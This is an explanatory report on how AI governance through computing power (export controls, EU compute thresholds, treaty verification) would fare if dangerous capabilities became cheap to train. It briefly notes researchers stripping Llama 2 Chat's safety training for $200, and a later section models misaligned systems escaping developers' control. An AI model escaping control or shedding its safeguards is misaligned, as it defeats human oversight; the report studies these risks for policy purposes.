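# AI risk strategy if dangerous capabilities no longer require large amounts of computing power

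## Computing power as a policy lever, and what decoupling means

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity that developers use to build and operate artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It has also become one of the main levers by which governments try to control those systems. The United States restricts the sale of AI chips to China. The European Union (EU) places extra duties on models whose training took more than a set amount of compute. Proposals for international agreements on advanced AI tend to rely on inspectors being able to find large stocks of chips. All of this policy assumes that dangerous AI needs a great deal of hardware. Decoupling is a situation in which the assumption fails, so that dangerous capability no longer depends on large amounts of compute. (Writers on trade use the same word for the separation of American and Chinese supply chains, which is a different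 matter.)

### Training and running a model

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the search for good values for those numbers. The developer feeds a language model text, has it predict each next token (a fragment of a word), measures the error, and nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Further rounds of training follow, using data such as worked examples or people's ratings of the model's answers. The parameters then stay fixed, and running the finished model is called inference.

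Researchers measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token and inference about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, while generating a 1,000-token answer would take 2 × 10^14, thirty billion times less. A service that gives 300 million such answers a day would use as much compute on inference in a hundred days as it took to train the model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44% of the compute of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, goes to inference.

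The number of chips needed for a training run depends on how much compute it uses and how long it lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, sees economic reasons to keep training runs to about nine months or less. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, peaks at 990 trillion operations per second. If a developer gets 30% of that in practice, one chip performs about 7 × 10^21 operations (FLOP) in nine months. Epoch AI put the largest training run then known, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Completing that run in nine months would take some 70,000 H100s, and a shorter run would need more.

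The main constraint on running one copy of a model is fitting its weights in the chips' memory. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, which three H100s can hold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of the largest models at the time took perhaps a few dozen chips.

### Why regulators chose compute

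Sastry and colleagues give the fullest statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware, and it rests on four properties.

Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and occupies an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

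Data and algorithms are different because people can copy them. Once a paper with a new training method is online, withdrawing it doesn't remove the copies people have already made. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Sastry and colleagues rated the ingredients of AI and the resulting trained model as follows.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
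|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements, and several of the authors worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the same group, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about that connection healthy. Still, the contrast between the first column and the others is hard to dispute. Few organisations can produce a frontier model (one of the most capable that exist at a given time), but the model is a file, so the "medium" excludability in the last column lasts only until somebody publishes or steals that file.

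### Three policies built on these properties

Export controls depend mostly on excludability and the narrow supply chain, but in practice they also involve much counting of chips and computing power. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule issued in January, Nvidia's H200 and similar chips can go to China after case-by-case review. Each chip must stay below 21,000 points of "total processing performance", shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, and an independent laboratory must test the goods. In November, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for supplying advanced chips to data centres anywhere that rent out significant computing power to companies headquartered in China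 and other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is 12 million points, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals roughly 570 chips at the 21,000-point ceiling, so the few dozen chips that run one copy of a large model fall far below it. The November rule also deleted the export classification for model weights, part of an earlier regime that the government never enforced, leaving hardware as the thing controlled.

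Compute thresholds rely on developers knowing roughly how much compute a training run will take, even though nobody can say in advance exactly what the model will be able to do. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2025). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that this duty can begin at the planning stage, because developers allocate compute for large runs ahead of time. A provider may contest the presumption by showing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold therefore serves as a filter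 for deciding which models deserve a closer look, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends. A fixed threshold can become outdated in two ways. As training budgets grow, more models cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to do so within months, while the Commission had not committed to an update. Better algorithms also allow developers to train capable models below the threshold, and raising it to cover fewer models would make this second problem worse.

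Any treaty limiting advanced AI would rely on all four properties, especially detectability. Each party would want evidence that the others were complying, without revealing its own secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest that satellite images of data centres could help one state judge another's capacity, and they discuss an international registry of AI chips. Outsiders can already make rough estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Satellite images alone would not be enough to verify compliance, since most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and a determined government could build underground at extra cost. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. For that, Sastry and colleagues look to nuclear arms control, where engineers have developed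 "information barriers" that confirm a fact about a warhead without revealing anything else.

### Three ways for capability to become cheap

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that their proposed compute controls work best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using it requires a large data centre. All three conditions weaken from year to year. Their reply distinguishes absolute from relative capability. Any fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach, but as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will come from a small number of developers whom regulators can find.

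That is a good reply for dangers that come from being ahead, such as a military advantage over a rival. It is much weaker for a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because such a model stays just as dangerous over time unless defences improve.

The question drew wide public attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that came close to the best American systems for what looked like a small fraction of the usual cost. Much of the debate that followed did not distinguish between making it cheaper to run a model, to reproduce an existing capability, and to create a new one.

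With cheap running, a model is expensive to train, but anyone who has the weights can run it on modest hardware. A criminal gang, a small state's intelligence service or a lone hobbyist could use it if they downloaded or stole the weights. The developer's safety training would not delay them for long. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics chip. Oversight of use fails first, because a cloud company cannot report a customer who doesn't need the cloud. Controls on training still work, because somebody had to build the model in a large data centre, and a regulator had a chance to examine it before the weights got out. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating development as well as deployment partly for this reason. Mass use also stays expensive, since running a million copies takes a million times the processing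 of running one.

Cheap reproduction means that a capability that first required a large amount of compute can soon be reproduced with much less, while the newest capabilities still require a large amount. Mid-sized companies, university groups and states under embargo could then train their own models instead of waiting for someone else's weights. The compute threshold is the first policy to fail. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23 three years later, and the EU's presumption would no longer cover it. Lowering the threshold to follow it would cover many harmless models, since the same article counts over 200 that had passed 10^23. Export controls hold up somewhat better, but they would only delay a rival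 they might once have stopped. A treaty could still police the largest training runs, but it could not keep last year's capabilities scarce.

In the extreme case, a competent team can train even the most capable systems with little compute. Anyone with the skill could do so, including groups that no government has heard of. Treaty verification would probably fail first, because a party could carry out a banned training run unnoticed in an office building. The other compute controls would fail next, although chips would still limit how many copies of a system an actor could run. This case requires returns to scale to flatten out, as well as an efficient algorithm. If extra compute still improved the results, the richest developers would use the new algorithm on their own clusters and pull ahead again. Even then, systems trained with little compute might be so capable that it hardly matters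 who has the better one, which for many risks would be just as bad.

In some narrow fields, AI systems are already highly capable with relatively little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at the task after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the figure for GPT-4. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, tried to account for such tools by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

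Open release and distillation both spread capability without making the original training any cheaper. Anyone can download, copy, alter and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and users pay nothing for training because the developer has already paid. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which saves much of the original cost but requires that a stronger model exist and that the copier can access its outputs. The low price of a distilled model is therefore poor evidence of what the same capability would cost a team with no stronger model to copy. Governments still have some influence over what spreads and when if the cheap models all derive from a few expensive ones within their reach, but not if independent teams can develop the same capabilities on small budgets.

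## Models of who gains when training gets cheaper

Cheaper training helps newcomers, but it also helps the leading companies, which can put the same savings into a better system. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how these two benefits combine, adapted from an earlier analysis of what happens when AI systems learn from less data.

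### The access effect and the performance effect

A developer spends an amount of money i on training. Hardware prices determine how much compute that money buys, b = h(i), and the developer's algorithms determine the performance that compute produces, p = a(b). Performance here means a hard technical measure, such as how well a language model predicts text. Pilz and colleagues call the combined function, p = a(h(i)), compute efficiency. Both h and a improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

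Each improvement that makes training cheaper has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given level of spending buys more performance for every actor, including the biggest spender.

Pilz and colleagues link performance to danger by assuming that an AI system gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. In the case of cheap reproduction, nobody can reach that threshold at first. After one round of improvements a large investor can, after another a mid-sized company can, and eventually an individual can. But by the time the company has X, the large investor may have reached a more dangerous Capability Y.

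Leading developers therefore tend to encounter dangerous capabilities first, at least in general-purpose systems. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the few largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They also conclude that these developers should test their systems for dangerous capabilities and tell governments what they find, because society can prepare between a capability's discovery and its spread. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add that governments may sometimes want to gain more time by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. The time to prepare may be shorter than in the model, because a developer that doesn't test thoroughly may learn what its system can do only after releasing it.

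Given its assumptions, a model of this kind can show the order of events but not their dates, because Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only to illustrate the idea and make no claim about the slopes. It also can't show whether a particular capability has a sharp threshold, or how much harm would follow from crossing it.

The basic version also assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors can use only the systems they train themselves. Allowing spending to change favours the leaders. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, released in 2023. Allowing actors to use published or stolen weights favours those behind the leaders.

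Researchers can test whether developers have equal access to new methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, separating the effect of compute from that of methods shared across the field and methods particular to one company. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but methods mattered much more below it. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold, with shared and company-specific methods contributing about equally. Shared methods alone reduced the compute needed about 7.5-fold, so an outsider who knew only those methods would have saved much less. The compute figures for the large proprietary models are outside estimates, but the main pattern held when the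 researchers excluded those models. This pattern suggests that secrecy slows the access effect without stopping it. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods to spread anyway, through leaks, staff who change employers and rivals who make the same discovery.

### Frontier targets, fixed-capability targets and the adaptation buffer

A government that wants to control AI may have either of two targets, and cheaper training affects them very differently. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes them in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A frontier target concerns the most capable systems at any given time, whatever they can do. A government might want to know how fast these systems are improving, or to limit how many countries can build them. Monitoring or restricting compute is a promising way to do this, because the cost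 of training the best system has kept rising.

A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. That level keeps getting cheaper to reach, so a policy that is reasonable for a different target can be hopeless for this one. Toner thinks export controls could realistically reduce the number of actors with clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but calls them useless for preventing anyone from assembling eight graphics chips in a basement.

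The adaptation buffer is the time between the date when a leading developer first reaches a dangerous capability (T1) and the date when that capability becomes widely available (T2). T2 will probably come because the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls, and it will come after T1 because the leader has a larger budget. During the buffer, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do, and can fix software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment.

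Toner describes two ways to gain more time to prepare. Developers can delay T2, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for a while, and researchers can forecast a capability before T1 so that preparation starts early. In 2025 she judged that forecasts of models that help novices make known pathogens were already clear enough that work on defences should begin. Her broader case against trying to prevent the spread of AI indefinitely rests on this reasoning, but she doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. She wouldn't be optimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and geopolitical turmoil.

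### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a system that took 10^26 FLOP to train. A consumer graphics chip (GPU) that sustains 10^14 operations per second performs about 3.16 × 10^21 in a year. The original run was some 31,700 times larger. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor g each year, the gap closes when g^t = 31,700, which gives

t = ln(31,700) / ln(g).

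Estimates of g vary widely. A standard figure for 2012–2023 is 3× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with a range from 2× to 50×. One method in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 60×. The table shows the number of years before each actor could start a year-long training run that reproduces the capability.

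| Hardware available | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 9.4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| One GPU, with new chips 1.4× faster each year | 7.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 GPUs | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The second row adds hardware progress at roughly its historical pace, which matters less than the uncertainty about algorithms. The third row shows how much the wait depends on the actor. A lone hobbyist might have to wait nine years to start something that a well-funded group could start in three.

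The calculation leaves out the cost of collecting data, the skill needed to train a model well, and the trial runs that fail. It also assumes that the required compute can keep falling to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with about 5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Nobody knows whether a model that small could have every capability of a 10^26 FLOP system.

Efficiency gains may also be smaller for smaller training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without important innovations of the preceding decade. They added other researchers' estimates for innovations they didn't test, and could explain a total gain of less than 100× at small scale. An earlier study had estimated a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference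 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over an older design grew with compute.

If future methods behave the same way, each will save a smaller share of compute than the last as the run needed for a fixed capability shrinks. If the yearly gain fell evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10× for a run of 10^26 FLOP to 2× for a run that fits on one GPU, the wait until the capability could be trained on one GPU would grow from 4.5 years to nearly eight.

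That is a serious reason to doubt the shortest times in the table, but the evidence has limits. Epoch AI points out that the experiments were tiny and that the researchers extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests the pattern may instead have arisen because developers were scaling up compute at the time and so found methods that suit large runs. People with little compute might look for different methods.

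The MIRI post gives two reasons why catching up may be faster than progress at the frontier. Followers can train on a stronger model's outputs, and they know from the start that the goal is achievable. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a similar warning that algorithmic progress may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones. A single measure of efficiency, like the one Pilz and colleagues use, can't capture that difference.

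Most importantly, the table covers only people who train their own system. The buffer ends earlier if somebody publishes or steals the weights of a model that others can afford to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best downloadable model for hacking only 6–7 months behind the closed frontier in October 2026, which is shorter than any wait in the table. The worked example is better read as a rough estimate of how long a capability could stay scarce if every developer kept its weights secure.

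### If returns to compute flatten

Diminishing returns reduce the value of a lead, but they don't by themselves shorten the waits in the table, because the formula has no term for the performance gained from extra compute.

The difference shows up in Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, who compare two developers that both start with $1,000. One keeps that budget, while the other increases its budget about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8×. The researchers measure performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, and use the formula

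loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is compute adjusted for better algorithms. Lower is better, and no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7.

With these numbers, the big spender's advantage peaks after a little over three years, at about 0.20. By year ten it has fallen to 0.09, even though the big spender's budget is then over 300,000 times larger. But the small developer's lag in years keeps growing. It needs nearly six years to match what the big spender achieved in three, and nearly ten to match what it achieved in five. So if returns flatten, defenders could have plenty of warning but get less use from the leader's better AI.

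The researchers call the period of large advantage a "governance window". During this period, rules can focus on a few developers, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful systems. The researchers acknowledge that this period also lets a small group accumulate power. Their result depends on systems learning from a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for systems that generate their own training data or compete against each other.

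### If a capability has a ceiling

A small difference in loss could still matter a great deal in practice. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much it matters depends on what one measures. Suppose one AI system gets 1% of steps wrong, another gets 0.1% wrong, and a single wrong step makes a task fail. They complete a ten-step task about 90% and 99% of the time, which looks close. But the longest task the first can complete half the time is about 69 steps, compared with 693 for the second.

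Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a success rate, the gap between a big spender and a small one eventually closes, provided both keep benefiting from better hardware and algorithms. On measures without a limit, such as task length, the gap usually persists, and closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. In chess, for example, programs can keep improving against one another even though a program on a cheap phone already beats the world champion.

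An attacker who needs reliable help with one biological protocol gains little from a system that is better than the task requires. A better system is still an advantage to an attacker who wants to hit as many targets as possible or outpace an active defender. Chip controls can therefore only delay a rival's access to the first kind of capability, but they might maintain a lasting gap in the second.

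Even when training is cheap and performance has reached a ceiling, a leader still has the advantage of more chips than its rivals. Pilz and colleagues suggest that it could run many more copies of an equally good system, for instance to look for software flaws before attackers find them.

### If attack is easier than defence

Running more copies of a model, or a better model, helps defenders only where they can turn it into protection. Pilz and colleagues doubt that they can in biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Toner accepts that frontier systems can help defend against less advanced ones, but treats this as one part of preparation, alongside measures that need no AI.

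Where attack has the advantage, the leader's position matters mainly because it provides warning. The outcome depends on whether defenders can finish their work within the buffer. Four years might be enough to reform the screening of DNA orders, but six months probably wouldn't be. If no defence seems feasible in time, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the capability itself, and should prepare the means in advance.

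### If one cheap system is uncontrollable

Misuse requires somebody with bad intentions, but a misaligned system, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, could do harm even if they mean well. The number of developers therefore matters whatever their intentions. Suppose each has a 1% chance of building a system that escapes control. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with five developers and over 99% with 500. This calculation assumes their mistakes are independent, so it overstates the danger if they all copy the same safe method.

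Fogelson and colleagues describe two views of what follows. If a single misaligned frontier system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the spread of such systems is alarming. If many well-behaved systems can together contain a bad one, the average behaviour of systems matters more, and wide access may even be protective. The equations can't be used to choose between these views because they model who can build a system, but not how systems interact.

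Pilz and colleagues note that even if a cautious leading developer recognises a system as uncontrollable and never deploys it, falling costs will bring the same system within reach of less careful developers. An agreement to pause works best while only a few developers can build such a system. Toner explicitly leaves the danger of uncontrollable systems out of her argument for adaptation. She writes that societies have long experience with powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines smarter and more capable than people. Extra time would help mainly if researchers used it to find a reliable method of control and later developers adopted that method.

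## The argument that advanced AI could suddenly become cheap

The waits in the worked example depend on compute needs falling by a steady factor each year. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a sudden drop instead. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a small group will discover a new kind of learning algorithm, after which a few chips will be enough to train superintelligence, an AI that reasons much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

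### From the human brain to a gaming chip

Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with similar structure, and he thinks it runs one general-purpose learning algorithm that starts out more or less random. The algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet with this one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning that nobody yet understands. He thinks language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and make up for it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

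Byrnes guesses that roughly one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022, which comes to 2 × 10^22 FLOP by his figure for GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers would use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks, or about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. Both numbers are at least 500 times below the EU's threshold.

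Byrnes then argues that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0–30 person-years over at most two years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go by playing against itself. People would notice such a system only once it could do something that language models couldn't, and he thinks its developers would by then have removed nearly every obstacle to superintelligence. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could use it.

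The brain shows that a different way of learning is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about when somebody will find it or whether a version for computer chips would be cheap. Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on his own views about what the brain computes, and commenters on the post gave higher estimates. One put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 at the time. Another objected that counting operations ignores the work of passing signals along the brain's many connections, and suggested, using unchecked figures from a chatbot, that matching the brain in this respect would take 5,000 modern chips. Most hobbyists couldn't afford either the computation or the chips, but a mid-sized company could easily afford the $200,000 computation.

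If Byrnes is right, the adaptation buffer almost disappears. He thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally. The research that matters would be small experiments with toy models, which people publish freely. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate these experiments that discussing it is a waste of time. A group with a long lead could choose to go slowly if it kept its algorithm secret, but he expects that to gain months at best.

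Byrnes would like advanced AI to arrive later, but he doubts that existing campaigns to delay it are helping. Most of them attack language models, and researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can simply agree. Almost all such researchers he can think of already describe their work in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". A campaign or rule that concerns only large language models doesn't cover their possible successors, whether or not those successors could run on a gaming chip.

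### Objections and replies

One objection is that, with billions of dollars at stake, somebody should have found such a method already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in lucrative technologies are rare, but he points to simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases, and to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved despite a $1 million prize. These examples show that a late discovery is possible, but they give no reason to expect one in any particular decade. Byrnes's guess is 5 to 25 years. One commenter argued instead that neuroscientists have long failed to find the brain's algorithm, so if language models stall, a replacement may be far off.

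Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that a new method may come but doubts that it would need little compute when it first became useful. He expects early versions to be inefficient, so someone with a much bigger cluster would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train superintelligence on a gaming chip. He adds that developers might combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make the change more gradual. Byrnes replies that imitation would probably get in the way, because a language model learns to repeat a baffling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would.

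Another commenter made a related point about evolution, which works in small steps that each have to be useful. If the brain's algorithm rests on 20 separate innovations, a machine with only some of them should work to some degree, and finding the rest could take years. Byrnes answers that such a machine would attract no attention as long as language models did better. That is plausible, but his scenario then depends partly on what people notice, and someone looking for weak early versions might find them.

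A system that learns by trial and error also needs time and computing power for the trials, and researchers have to train each new design to find out whether it is any good. Byrnes expects these demands to be small. He argues that computers can gather many experiences in parallel, assumes that the system would learn at least 100 times faster than a human, and expects that anyone facing a year-long training run would first spend a few months speeding up the algorithm.

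If Greenblatt's estimates are right, human-level AI could become cheap while superintelligence stayed expensive. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved AlphaZero by perhaps two to four standard deviations on the scale of human Go players, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI systems that match top human experts, Greenblatt expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. A system that reached a skilled human's level on ten H100s in two weeks would then need about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to become strongly superhuman, which only a few developers can afford.

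### What language models could do by late 2026

Byrnes's scenario also requires that language models don't reach superintelligence first. He wrote in 2025 that they never would, because imitation is naturally limited to existing human knowledge. He expected them to remain a "mundane productivity enhancer" for researchers, like a code editor. On the podcast Doom Debates in early 2026, he dropped the word "plateau" because language models might keep improving in some respects, as chess engines do at chess. He also said he was somewhat surprised by how much they could do, but he still expected them to struggle more on tasks further from anything people had done or written down.

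A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since become evidence against his view. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but Claude had no existing proof to imitate. So a model can go beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics, at least when it works with an expert.

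Byrnes could answer that mathematics is unusually favourable to language models, because a computer can check every step and so determine during training whether a model has succeeded. His test of general ability is whether an AI can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and no computer can check a business plan in that way. Language models may still lack something that people have, but this weaker claim gives much less reason to think that general ability requires a different method.

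The proof also makes it more plausible that language models will discover the better learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes considered this unlikely, but said it wouldn't much change his concerns if it happened, because he worries about what comes after the discovery.

### AI systems that search for better methods

The second route to advanced AI that needs less compute is to use AI in AI research, which requires no breakthrough in neuroscience. AI systems already write code and help run experiments at the companies that build them. If they speed up the search for better training methods, compute needs may fall faster.

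The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

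Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no bottleneck that would stop the trend. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

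In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

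METR's estimate of how much AI contributed to the acceleration is more doubtful than the acceleration itself. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's doubling came a year later and may be the same one-off gain. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

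Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, has a different objection. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli illustrates this with a model of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Allowing for growth in compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. Greenblatt's best guess, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that AI assistance as useful as making all employees work four times faster would make AI progress only 1.75 times faster.

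None of this shows that training a model to a given level of capability now takes less compute. METR measured how fast one company's best models improve, not how much compute a newcomer would need to match last year's. Still, if Anthropic's training compute didn't grow faster than before, the company is probably getting more out of each unit. But some of the gains may appear only in very large training runs, and others may rest on data that a small team couldn't afford. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that would help settle this, but Anthropic redacted them. The company said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

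Finding a method can also take more compute than using it. The search requires so many experiments that large companies, which regulators can find, will probably make most of the discoveries on this route. Tadepalli therefore favours limits on research compute. But if the resulting algorithm could run on a few chips, those limits would help only until the method spread, and an employee can pass on an idea more easily than a copy of a model's weights.

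If the doubled pace carried over fully to compute needs, they would fall 100× a year instead of 10×, and the wait before one consumer chip could start to reproduce a 10^26 FLOP system would shrink from 4.5 years to about 2.3. Defenders could still watch compute needs fall during that shorter period, which Byrnes's scenario would not allow.

### Whether to plan for ungovernable worlds

Some people in AI safety debates accept that frontier AI may become cheap to develop, but conclude that planners should mostly ignore the possibility. They argue that if almost anyone can train superintelligence and no state can stop them, governance achieves almost nothing, so effort should go to scenarios where it can change the outcome. Byrnes reasons similarly when he dismisses regulation of toy-model research.

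The argument is partly sound. A measure's expected benefit is the sum of its benefits in each possible world, weighted by the probability of that world. A world where no measure has any effect therefore doesn't change how measures compare, however likely that world is. But other measures might still work in a world where compute controls fail.

In a hypothetical example, a million dollars spent on treaty verification reduces risk by one unit if advanced AI still needs large data centres, and by nothing if it doesn't. The same money spent on safety methods for brain-like AI reduces risk by two units if advanced AI doesn't need large data centres, and by nothing if it does. If there is a 30% chance that it doesn't need them, verification is slightly better, with an expected reduction of 0.7 units against 0.6. At 40%, the safety methods are better, with 0.8 units against 0.6. Planners could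 ignore the possibility of advanced AI without large data centres altogether only if the safety methods would not reduce risk in that case.

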